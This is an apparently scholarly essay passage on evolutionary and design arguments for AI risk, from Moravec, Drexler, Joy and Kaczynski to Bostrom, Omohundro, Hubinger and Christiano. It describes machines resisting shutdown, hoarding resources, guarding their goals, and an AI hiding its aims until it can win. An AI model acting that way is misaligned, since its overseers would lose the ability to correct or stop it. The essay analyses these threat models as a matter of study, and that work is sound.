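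These problems are much less serious for computer files, which have definite boundaries and which machines copy exactly. The failure of memetics as a theory of culture is therefore weak evidence against replicators in software. But machines now also pass on information by rewriting it, which is much closer to what Sperber described.

### Language models that pass text to one another

Since 2024, researchers have had language models play the telephone game, in which each player passes on the message it received from the previous player. Small random changes could make the chains drift apart, or different chains could converge on similar messages.

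*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports preliminary results from a chain of 50 models that retold a story. The story changed in bursts between stable periods. The word "magic" lasted almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared after a few retellings. A single chain cannot distinguish drift from convergence, because there is no second chain to compare it with.

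In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed many starting texts along chains of language models and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. These measures tended to move towards particular values, called attractors, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. The attractors varied with the model and its instructions. A model told to be accurate, for example, may behave differently without that instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a version of the game in which the models are told only to relay the message, with 100 chains of 15 steps in each condition.

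A simple calculation shows how an attractor can arise. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated rewriting as a process in which each text depends only on the previous text and the instructions. Suppose a model turns casual text formal 20% of the time and formal text casual 5% of the time. After ten rewrites, a text that started casual has a 75% chance of being formal, and one that started formal has an 81% chance. Both figures approach 80%, so the starting style hardly matters any more.

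Drift can also make text more uniform. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses the case where each generation of text is a limited sample based on the last and no wording has an advantage. Rare wordings drop out by chance, and eventually only one continuation remains for each context. If two wordings start at 30% and 70%, the rarer one has a 30% chance of surviving. Separate chains can therefore settle on different wordings, whereas a shared attractor brings them together.

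*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares chains in this way and finds that they converge. Over ten generations, a measure of the difference between them (zero for identical distributions) fell from 0.042 to 0.019. They moved towards a common style with regular word forms and fewer kinds of sentence. At the estimated rate, they would complete 95% of the change by generation 17. Filtering the text for quality halved the rate, which would delay that point to about generation 33. The chains were already fairly similar at the start, so this is weaker evidence about texts that begin far apart.

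On this evidence, rewriting by language models tends to converge, at least in style and tone, while some details disappear at random. This doesn't require natural selection. In a simple chain every text has exactly one successor, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from D, the difference between offspring and parents. Selection could occur if some texts had more successors than others, but a strong attractor would keep removing the differences that selection needs. The attractor comes largely from the model's training, so the people who train a model can influence where such chains end up even if nobody reads the texts in between.

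## The dispute over machine successors, 1986 to 2004

Ten years after Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene*, the engineer Eric Drexler applied it to machines small enough to build things atom by atom. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) promised cheap abundance from such machines and warned that self-copying ones could destroy life on Earth if they got loose. Two years later, the roboticist Hans Moravec published a cheerful forecast of robots taking over from humanity. Engineers and scientists argued publicly about these possibilities for the next 15 years.

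Most writers in this dispute expected machines to rival human intelligence by around the middle of the twenty-first century, to help make their own successors, and to keep improving because competition rewards whoever improves them. They disagreed about whether the outcome would be a loss and whether anybody could prevent it.

### Moravec's timetable

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected machines to match people within forty years. He thought of culture as a second inheritance, kept in brains, libraries and computers instead of genes, and he saw machines doing more each year to maintain it. Once machines could repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture could go on evolving without biological humans or their DNA.

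He based his later dates on a comparison between eyes and computers, which Moravec explains in *Rise of the Robots*. The circuitry of the human retina detects edges or movement about ten million times a second. A robot's vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that circuitry, which gives roughly 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, had given lower figures for the same four generations of robots:

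| Generation | New ability | MIPS, earlier estimate | MIPS, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by 2010 | Carries out programmed chores | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second | Learns from success and failure | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Third | Rehearses actions in a simulated world | 1 million | 5 million |
| Fourth, by 2040 | Reasons and generalises | 3 million | 100 million |

Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed for a human-level robot by a factor of more than thirty but still expected one by 2040. The increase amounts to only about five doublings, which would take about five years at the annual doubling rate he estimated for the 1990s. This calculation covers only hardware. He assumed that software would follow, with revenue from each generation of robots funding the development of the next.

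### A pension for the human race

Moravec did not expect people to win an open competition with such machines. In *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), he compares humans to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which were eliminated by mammals with slightly more effective bodies that came from the north when a land bridge joined the two continents. The computer scientist Bill Joy quotes the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In a completely free market, Moravec argues, robot industries would likewise compete for matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. The history is less one-sided than he suggests, since opossums moved north and still thrive there. But his argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because the robots could displace humans by outbidding them, without attacking anyone.

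People who owned the robot industries would not starve, though, because they would receive the profits. Moravec recognized this, and expected that a majority living on odd jobs for a few hereditary owners would vote to change the system. He proposed taxing the robot companies and paying everybody a pension, with a retirement age that gradually fell "towards birth". Robots would have no vote. Their makers would build company law into them as a set of desires, and law-abiding companies would join forces against any that broke it.

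Moravec himself describes two pressures that could undermine this arrangement. Communities will have to compete for companies, which will leave if taxed too heavily. Companies that must please human customers will also learn enough about human psychology to steer people much as adults steer toddlers. He doesn't ask how this would affect the way people vote. The built-in laws might forbid political manipulation, but the voters who write those laws could be manipulated into changing them.

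In Moravec's scenario, anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth. Elsewhere in the solar system, former humans and stray company divisions would redesign themselves at will, without taxes or human voters. Moravec nevertheless held that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because no designer can foresee the effects of changing something more complex than itself. Redesigned beings that made big mistakes would perish. Each survivor would keep a set of basic principles that it rarely altered, and the principles that worked best would slowly spread.

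This is a fairly complete selection argument, with deliberate variation and natural selection among the results. It is hard to reconcile with Moravec's reassurances. He wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values", and in an interview quoted by Elon University he denied that they would mean humanity's extinction, any more than children mean the extinction of their parents. But if selection determines which principles last, the machines will keep human values only where those values help them survive. He expected decency to help, since trustworthy beings find more partners, but this protects those who have something to trade. He also expected any entity that fell behind its neighbours to be "eaten", and he expected Earth to be the slowest place in the solar system.

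### Merging with the successors, or shaping them

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for a machine that reads aloud to blind people, avoided some of these difficulties by arguing that humans would themselves become the successors. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted, as Bernal had in 1929, that people would gradually replace their bodies and brains with technology. By the end of the twenty-first century, he thought, there would be no clear line between humans and computers. He expected progress to accelerate because each new technology provides better tools for making the next. When Joy raised the idea with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

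Joy doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be that person, or even human, and thought robots would "in no sense be our children". Gradual change doesn't settle whether the result is a loss or a gain, because people can get used to either, as Forster's characters got used to mouldy fruit.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin shared both the hope and the fear. In *Artificial Life* (1990), they predicted that organisms designed by humans would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years and then evolve into something else. They listed eight properties of living things, such as self-reproduction and a metabolism, and found that computer viruses already had most of them. The viruses fell short mainly because small changes usually broke them, and because they evolved through the programmers who rewrote them, as Butler had said of steam engines.

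Farmer and Belin expected later organisms to change extremely fast because their evolution would be partly Lamarckian. In their example, a giraffe decides that longer necks would be useful and edits its offspring's genes. This is a loose use of "Lamarckian", since the giraffe passes on a plan rather than a neck it has lengthened by stretching. But it explains the speed, because a designer, like Turing's experimenter, need not wait for the right mutation. The designer does have to know what the change will do, which they admitted is hard when genes affect one another.

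They estimated that a brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at 100 bits a second, and that computers would have comparable power by about 2025. Computing power had grown roughly a thousandfold every twenty years, so even if the estimate was off by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by only twenty years. Software was much harder to predict. They expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the century if the software needed only a few breakthroughs.

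Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. They cited a NASA study which found that 100 metric tons of equipment on the Moon could start a self-reproducing aluminium mine. They worried more about war. In Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, two sides on a distant planet jam each other's weapons satellites, so they make the satellites more independent and, because carrying material into space is expensive, self-reproducing. The satellites evolve into a hostile ring that nobody on the planet can control. Farmer and Belin concluded that countries should agree to ban such weapons before building any, because if they waited, it might be too late to dismantle them.

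They also urged readers not to reject artificial life out of narrow self-regard. No species lasts forever, they argued, and humans may be the first to create their own successor. The first point is true, but it gives no reason to hasten human extinction, just as mortality gives a person no reason to risk an early death. They argued more convincingly that people will choose the first machines' drives, so the choice between building weapons and building useful tools could have lasting effects.

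### Runaway copies and the will to survive

In his warning, Drexler supposed that a molecular replicator could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours of doubling, there would be about 69 billion replicators. By his figures, they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, if they had enough raw material. In a passage that Joy quotes, Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust in days. Enthusiasts called this the "gray goo" problem, though Drexler pointed out that the replicators need not be gray or gooey, and that they might be superior in an evolutionary sense without having any value.

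Gray goo requires reproduction but not evolution. Replicators that copied themselves perfectly would be just as destructive, and the calculation does not depend on whether they are intelligent.

The British engineer Kevin Warwick gave selection a role in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that companies would keep automating because it was profitable, and that armies would keep giving weapons more autonomy for fear of falling behind. Some machines able to modify themselves might drift towards a "will to survive", and these would be more likely to resist being turned off, even if nobody had intended it. He concluded that humans would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot".

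Reviewers objected to the way Warwick wrote about machines. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, picked out a passage suggesting that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after beating him in the first game. Durant thought that computers express human power rather than threaten it. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, in *Human Physiology*, called machines man-made organs, much as the machines' defender does in *Erewhon*, and added that people could use other machines to fight any that rebelled.

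Durant was right about the chess, but Warwick's point about survival does not depend on machines having human motives. Programs that are harder to remove, for whatever reason, are more likely to remain after people try to remove them all. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way, without having any motives. Warwick still needed to show that machines would vary in this way and that people would fail to notice. The other machines would also not be much help if the same pressures had shaped them.

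### Kaczynski's argument about drift

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, sent home-made bombs that killed three people and injured nearly two dozen others over 17 years, according to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013). He offered to stop the killing if a major newspaper printed his essay against industrial society, and The Washington Post (1995) published it that September. His brother read it, suspected Kaczynski had written it and contacted the FBI.

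A few paragraphs of the essay deal with intelligent machines. Kaczynski supposes that such machines can do everything better than people and that people let them make their own decisions. He expects neither a deliberate surrender nor a revolt, and argues as follows:

1. As society grows more complex, people hand more decisions to machines because the machines decide better.
2. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make.
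3. People then cannot turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

If people do keep control, he continues, a small elite will hold it and will no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, while a kind one would look after them and engineer them to be content, like domestic animals.

The idea of drift predated Kaczynski. He owed much to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies adopt the most efficient method in every field almost automatically, so nobody really chooses their overall direction. *Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, also has a section on "technological drift".

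The first step of the argument is plausible, because each decision to rely on a machine can be sensible. The third step needs more support. A society that cannot do without machines may still be able to replace one machine with another, just as a country that cannot do without electricity can close a power station. This helps only if somebody can tell which machine is making the worse decisions, and according to the second step, people will lose the ability to make those decisions themselves. But judging a decision is often easier than making it. Patients who can't perform surgery can still tell whether they recovered. The argument is most convincing where results take decades to appear or have no clear measure.

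Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society, including its factories and technical books. He accepted that many people would die, because the population could not feed itself without advanced technology. The machine treatise in *Erewhon* acknowledges the same danger and therefore proposes abolishing only recent inventions. Kaczynski rejected any such compromise, claiming that anyone who keeps some modern technology must keep most of it. This is his least plausible claim, since countries have given up particular technologies and kept the rest.

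Kurzweil reprinted the passage in his 1999 book and named its author only on the following page. He replied that there are too many people and too little nature left for them to go back to. This is a good reason to reject the remedy, but it doesn't answer the argument about drift. It even supports that argument, since it also means that people can no longer do without their machines.

### Joy's call to give up research

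Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a preprint of Kurzweil's book. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the attacks criminally insane, but he saw "some merit" in the reasoning. He then made his own broader case in *Wired* magazine in April 2000.

Joy claimed that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large installations, but he feared that the newer technologies would need only knowledge, so small groups could use them to cause mass destruction. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and thought it a small step from such a robot to a robot species that makes "evolved copies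 of itself".

Self-replication does not separate twentieth-century weapons from twenty-first-century technologies so neatly. The Soviet Union had already prepared smallpox, which copies itself, as a weapon. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics also differ in how close they are to self-replication. Genetic engineers work with cells that already reproduce, but nobody had built a molecular replicator by 2000. A robot that copied itself would need the mines, factories and suppliers that von Neumann's proof assumed, so a robot could be intelligent without being close to reproducing itself.

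Joy thought defences would be as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system for the whole planet, but a faulty one might attack living things. That left what Joy called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

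Joy's precedent is encouraging because a country gave up a self-replicating weapon on the grounds that others could easily copy it. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Biological weapons also had no customers, whereas Joy acknowledged that the newer technologies were mostly commercial and that their civilian and military uses would be hard to separate. He was in effect asking companies and countries to give up something profitable, which the Erewhonians did only through a civil war.

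### Could anybody stop?

Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec met that April at a Stanford symposium, which Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* calls the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. The organiser, Douglas Hofstadter, invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. The panel did not include the philosopher John Searle, who had told Kurzweil in Joy's hearing that robots could not be conscious. Searle's objection counts against people moving into machines, but not against the possibility that unconscious machines, like those in Eliot's chapter, could displace people.

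In a talk transcribed in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero". He said that a company that slightly improves one process grows at another's expense, and he recalled the advice to American manufacturers in the 1980s to "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". This is the argument about competing owners from *Erewhon*. Joy accepted that competition was driving the research and thought this made an agreement urgent.

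Moravec also answered the fear of terrorism. He said that anyone can learn to make explosives, but societies have developed ways to cope, as organisms developed immune systems. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, but perhaps a thousand times as many people would then work on stopping it as had worked on making it. This reply works for most diseases, but it assumes that the defenders have time, which they would not have against gray goo, if gray goo is possible. At Drexler's rate of copying, a week allows about 600 doublings, so a replicator with access to enough material would have used it up long before anybody had a remedy.

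Kurzweil's main reply, in his essay "Promise and Peril", was that giving up whole fields would deprive sick people of cures and drive research into secrecy, where responsible scientists would know less about it. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop progress. He supported narrower limits, such as a ban on replicators able to survive in the wild. He also pointed to computer viruses as a threat that defenders had so far contained, though Joy had already granted that self-replication does less damage in a network than in the physical world. The two were closer than they sounded, since Joy asked for limits on technologies that are "too dangerous", and much of the disagreement was over how many belong in that category.

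Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, complained that Joy had left out society's effect on technology. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and accidents such as Chernobyl greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Public opposition had also turned genetically modified crops from an apparently unstoppable business into a troubled one within about a year. Brown and Duguid thought futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", taking every step after the first for granted. Warnings such as Joy's can also prevent what they predict by prompting people to act.

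Brown and Duguid's cases show that Moravec's "essentially zero" is too strong, because companies had wanted to sell nuclear power and modified crops and often could not. The cases are less reassuring about machines that people enjoy using and come to rely on. Many people also turned against nuclear power only after accidents, and a society can learn from an accident only if it survives. Brown and Duguid's argument about robots relied mostly on what robots could not yet do, such as learn in any significant way. Those limits were a reason not to panic in 2000, but they were little evidence of what robots would be able to do by 2040.

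Drexler returned to the subject with Chris Phoenix in "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), where they argued that useful nanotechnology does not require free-living replicators. Molecular machines could be fixed in place inside a factory, unable to live off natural materials or mutate. One such factory could still make parts for another, so production could grow very quickly, but only while people supplied designs and materials. Phoenix and Drexler recommended banning anything that resembled a dangerous replicator, but considered new weapons a more serious concern because armies would pay for them.

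This is a good answer to Joy's fear of a laboratory accident with molecular machines. It doesn't cover somebody who builds a replicator on purpose, which they thought possible but very difficult, or genetic engineering, which starts from organisms that already reproduce. It also doesn't affect Kaczynski's argument, in which no machine has to copy itself. Brown and Duguid came closest to answering Kaczynski, since they showed that public institutions can restrain a technology. But governments, courts and regulators may be less able to restrain machines if they come to depend on them for their own decisions.

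## How AI risk writing turned from selection to design

In Moravec's account, natural selection determined what robots became once they moved into space. The economist Robin Hanson used the same idea to predict what would happen to people who turned themselves into software, and Nick Bostrom asked whether anyone could prevent it. But within a few years of 2004, Bostrom and other leading writers on AI risk were mostly discussing what a single powerful machine would do in pursuit of its goals instead.

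### Workers who can copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that engineers would learn to copy human brains into computers before they could design a machine with human-level intelligence. They would record the state and connections of every small part of a brain and run a model of it, much as a programmer can move a program to a new computer without understanding how it works. The resulting "upload" would behave like the original person.

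A copied adult needs no childhood or training. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to let investors copy her as long as each copy can earn enough to find life worth living. If a few lawyers are willing to do this, copying continues until wages fall close to the lowest wage any of them will accept. A large share of contract lawyers may then be copies of one person.

Hanson expected uploads' values to evolve, because those willing to work hard for little pay would multiply, and lenders would seek them out. He thought selection would favour whatever earned a family of copies the best long-term return. Uploads that spent money on "frills" would become less common, and so would those that made copies just because they liked having them around. The survivors would probably think the death of a recent copy no worse than forgetting a party.

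Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares or land could grow richer even as their wages fell. They would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". He did not mean this as a warning, and he preferred taxing uploads to banning them.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied similar reasoning to space colonies, which Bernal had also expected to compete. In his model, each colony grows at a star and then launches seeds towards other stars, where the first to arrive takes possession. If more than one seed per colony survives on average to found another, some colonists could leave earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way, and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and take over the frontier. This would continue until, on average, only one of the seeds each colony launches succeeds.

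Even small differences in speed would matter, because after a million years, colonists who averaged 10% of the speed of light would be 1,000 light-years ahead of those who averaged 9.9%. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire, because colonists at the frontier would use up whatever supported fast growth and move on instead of building lasting civilisations.

This depends on colonies having different values and making their own decisions, on nobody enforcing property rights in empty star systems, and on many generations passing. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes fairly short hops between stars. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that settlers who travel very long distances in one hop would go through few generations, leaving selection less time to work. Hanson (2008) returned to the subject and wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our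 descendants coordinate.

### A single power to stop the competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways competition could eliminate what people value even as life grows more complex. In the first, uploaded minds hire specialised modules to do arithmetic, hold conversations and finally make decisions for them, because doing everything themselves is inefficient. The result could be a rich society with nobody conscious in it, like the planet of machines that Eliot's Theophrastus imagined. In the second, the workers remain conscious but give up humour, love, games and art, which no longer help them compete. Bostrom argues that past progress is poor evidence against either outcome, but he doesn't predict that either will happen.

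Bostrom doubts it would be enough for people who enjoy such things to pay for them out of their own earnings. More productive agents might rob these people or lobby for unfair laws. Their own values might also change over the generations, and each of them might leave it to others to preserve a way of life they all want to keep.

Even if nobody robbed them, the hobbyists could become insignificant. If they start with the same wealth as those who never rest, but theirs grows by 9% a year instead of 10%, their share of the total falls to 29% after a century and to about 0.01% after a thousand years. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome a disaster because the resources could have supported better lives. That is debatable, since the hobbyists would be about 5,500 times richer after the first century than when they began.

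Bostrom proposes changing what selection rewards, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising more human kinds of mind. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, and selection would then act between countries. He concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a self-enforcing moral code, or a benevolent superintelligent machine. He admits that creating one could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

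Smaller groups may have more options than he allows. Carl Shulman suggested that a close-knit family of uploads could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences changed their values, and be replaced by new copies of the same saved original. This could preserve a family's values without a world authority, but it would work just as well for a family with no interest in art or love, and it would not stop a more productive family from outgrowing the rest.

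In this paper Bostrom mentions "self-enhancing AI with an ill-conceived goal system" only in a list of sudden catastrophes, which he sets aside to discuss how the world might end gradually. Over the next ten years he came to focus more on that kind of AI than on a gradual end.

### How much selection is enough?

Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, had argued that selection will never stop as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that this shows only that there will be some selection pressure, not how much. Starting from the Price equation, he listed what evolution needs in order to build complex adaptations. His list goes beyond Lewontin's three conditions by requiring:

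1. Large differences, both in characteristics and in how much things reproduce.
2. A lasting correlation between the two.
3. Accurate inheritance over many generations.
4. Frequent births that make up a significant part of the population.
5. Many rounds in which all of this remains true.

Designers could keep Drexler's molecular replicator from evolving much, even though it copies itself in 1,000 seconds and seems a good candidate for natural selection. They could encrypt its instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the whole message. Errors would then produce devices that do not work, which would remove nearly all heritable variation.

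Yudkowsky considered one remaining possibility, an assembly fault that each device builds into its offspring. Suppose the fault saves one atom and cuts the copying time to 999.99999 seconds. If one device in a million had it, the faulty type would need about two billion generations, or 63,000 years, to make up half the population. The replicators would run out of material long before that. Even if each consisted of a single atom, 266 doublings would use up the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. Births would then almost stop, and so would evolution. Yudkowsky found this the most frightening thing about gray goo, because it could consume the Earth and nothing interesting would ever happen afterwards.

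The test shows that replicators need not evolve into anything cleverer, but it doesn't show that selection among them is harmless. A commenter on the post imagined replicators with a built-in switch that stops them from multiplying. If a single mutation breaks one device's switch, that device's descendants keep multiplying after all the others have stopped. This takes one step of selection and no new complexity. The commenter added that Hanson's colonists are a similar case, since the fastest type could be present from the start and only has to become common. Encryption would probably prevent this failure, but another commenter doubted that manufacturers would accept devices that must constantly decrypt their instructions.

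Yudkowsky also applied his list of conditions to companies. They compete and sometimes produce spin-offs, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, so the effects of selection fade within a few generations, whereas a gene with a 3% advantage may take 768 generations to spread. He concluded that the complex features of companies come mainly from human intelligence, and that bankruptcy only removes some of the failures. Readers objected that companies copy one another's methods without producing spin-offs. The objection is fair, but such copying is rarely accurate enough to meet his condition on inheritance.

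Hanson's uploads meet the conditions for natural selection much better than companies do. Their copies are exact, their generations can be very short, and some reproduce far more than others. So the post is a good reply to the claim that selection is unavoidable, but a weak reply to Hanson's particular forecast.

### Goals without ancestors

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason machines might be dangerous even if they did not evolve in a population. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

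In a talk in Memphis in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described a robot whose only aim is to play chess. If somebody unplugs it, it plays no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. More computers, energy and time would help it play more and better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to keep its goal, since a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. Omohundro said that without careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

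Kevin Warwick argued that machines would acquire a will to survive through selection among them. Omohundro argued that a robot could acquire one without rivals or ancestors, as long as it had a goal and enough intelligence to see what would help it achieve that goal. He thought such a machine would also be under pressure to make its preferences consistent, and that this pressure would be even stronger than evolution's. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Competitors in nature or in a market exploit such inconsistencies only when they find a way to do so, whereas a machine that can redesign itself would look for every possible weakness in advance.

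This last step is doubtful. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker, and may save effort by not fixing them. Omohundro himself warned that a small mistake in redesign could permanently change a machine's goals, and a machine that could not rule this out might prefer to stay as it was. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume. The argument that a machine would avoid being unplugged is stronger, because it requires only a goal that extends into the future. A robot whose goals did not extend beyond its current game would have no reason to avoid being switched off afterwards.

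Bostrom turned Omohundro's idea into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, keeping their final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom writes that an alien shaped by evolution would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

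Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited demands for resources, with or without competitors. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that there really are 32, as long as checking doesn't set back its other goals. In 2004 Bostrom had proposed a singleton as protection against competition, the source of the danger Hanson described. But a singleton could still make unlimited demands, and the main example in the 2012 paper is a superintelligent singleton that might colonise the universe to calculate more digits of pi.

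### What remained of evolution

Writers on AI risk continued to use evolution, partly as an analogy. In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared training an AI system to natural selection. Selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and status and who use contraception. Training might likewise produce a system that performs well while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. In one example, a system learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour won't show which until it meets a blue door.

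In 2004, Bostrom had noted that few men donate as much sperm as they can. He inferred that selection had not yet caught up with modern conditions but might do so in future. Hubinger and colleagues were instead interested in the mismatch itself, between what people do and what selection favors. Their argument also applies to a single system that training repeatedly adjusts, even if that system has no offspring or rivals.

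Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) still has a chapter on competition, which covers "multipolar" outcomes in which no single system dominates. In it he compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. He also returns to the mindless outsourcers and calls their world "a Disneyland without children". But most of the book is about how to control a single superintelligence or give it suitable goals.

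Many more people encountered the older worry in "Meditations on Moloch", a July 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. "Moloch" is his name for competition that makes everybody sacrifice something they value. In *Book Review* (2016), about Hanson's later book on uploads, Alexander writes that Hanson has influenced his thinking more than almost anyone.

One of the essay's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. If all of them run filters at $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who switches the filter off earns $999 while the rest earn $699. The others are then tempted to do the same, and if they all do, they earn nothing.

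Yudkowsky's conditions do not rule out this kind of loss, because the farmers can bring it about in one generation just by responding to incentives. But Alexander took his remedy from the other side of the debate. He wanted a superintelligence with human values to take charge and end the competition, a kind of singleton that Bostrom listed in 2004.

### One system or many

If the first superintelligence could take charge in this way, competition would not need a separate solution, and getting that one machine's goals right would matter more than anything else. But this assumes that one system will pull so far ahead that no rival can restrain it. Good's intelligence explosion was an early reason to expect such a lead, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether to expect one on a blog in 2008. Their exchange later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

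Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, perhaps within a single project. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to keep using its tools to improve its tools until it suddenly dominates most industries. Investors would want to know why no earlier company had managed this. Hanson answered that progress usually comes from many innovations spread across an economy, and that firms buy or copy one another's improvements.

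UberTool is a good reason to ask for evidence of a sudden takeover, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, since no earlier company had tools that could invent things on their own. The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson in an exchange published by Econlib (2016). One premise in Yudkowsky's case for AI risk was that AI might gain ability very rapidly or end up far ahead. Caplan rejected that premise "at least in spirit", though he accepted another, that an AI might hide its real aims until it was almost certain to win.

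Yudkowsky's requirements for evolution show that competition is not enough to produce complex adaptations, and Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot shows that a machine can be dangerous without competition. Both arguments hold whether one laboratory builds advanced AI or fifty do, but neither shows that competition can safely be ignored. That conclusion depends on the assumption that one system will suddenly take over, which Yudkowsky defended and Hanson disputed. Many later discussions of a single superintelligence started from that assumption. Bostrom was more careful, and wrote in 2012 that the presence of powerful rivals complicates the predictions "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

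Even if one system took over suddenly, earlier competition could influence which system it was and how much care its makers had taken. Hendrycks later made this possibility central to the subject. If several systems shared power instead, the two lines of argument would reinforce each other. Suppose nine out of ten AI systems have goals they can satisfy with modest resources, while the tenth has a goal that more resources would always advance. Omohundro's argument explains why the tenth would expand, and Hanson's explains why it could end up with nearly all the resources even though most designers had done their work well.

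## The return of selection arguments, 2019 to 2026

In the 2020s several companies trained competing models and replaced them every few months, while many other developers adapted published models. No single system suddenly pulled ahead of all the others, and people gradually put these systems to work on more tasks. Writers on AI risk once again had a changing population of machines to explain, and some returned to selection arguments.

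Hendrycks gave reasons to expect this variety to last. An army and an advertising agency want different things from an AI system, a group of different models usually makes fewer mistakes than one model, and many systems working in parallel finish sooner than one working alone. Selection arguments nevertheless remained a minority interest. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, the philosopher Maarten Boudry found it strange that most commentators still relied on instrumental convergence, when natural selection is proven to produce selfish creatures.

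### Training as a kind of selection

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected people to deploy AI widely before any disaster. He doubted that disaster would come from one malicious system that surprised its makers, and described two ways wide deployment could go wrong.

One possibility is that AI gets better at whatever people can measure. A campaign can use trial and error to find out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him work out whether voting for her would bring about the society he wants. If systems that pursue measurable goals run more and more of the world, police forces will reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and companies will raise profits by manipulating customers. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

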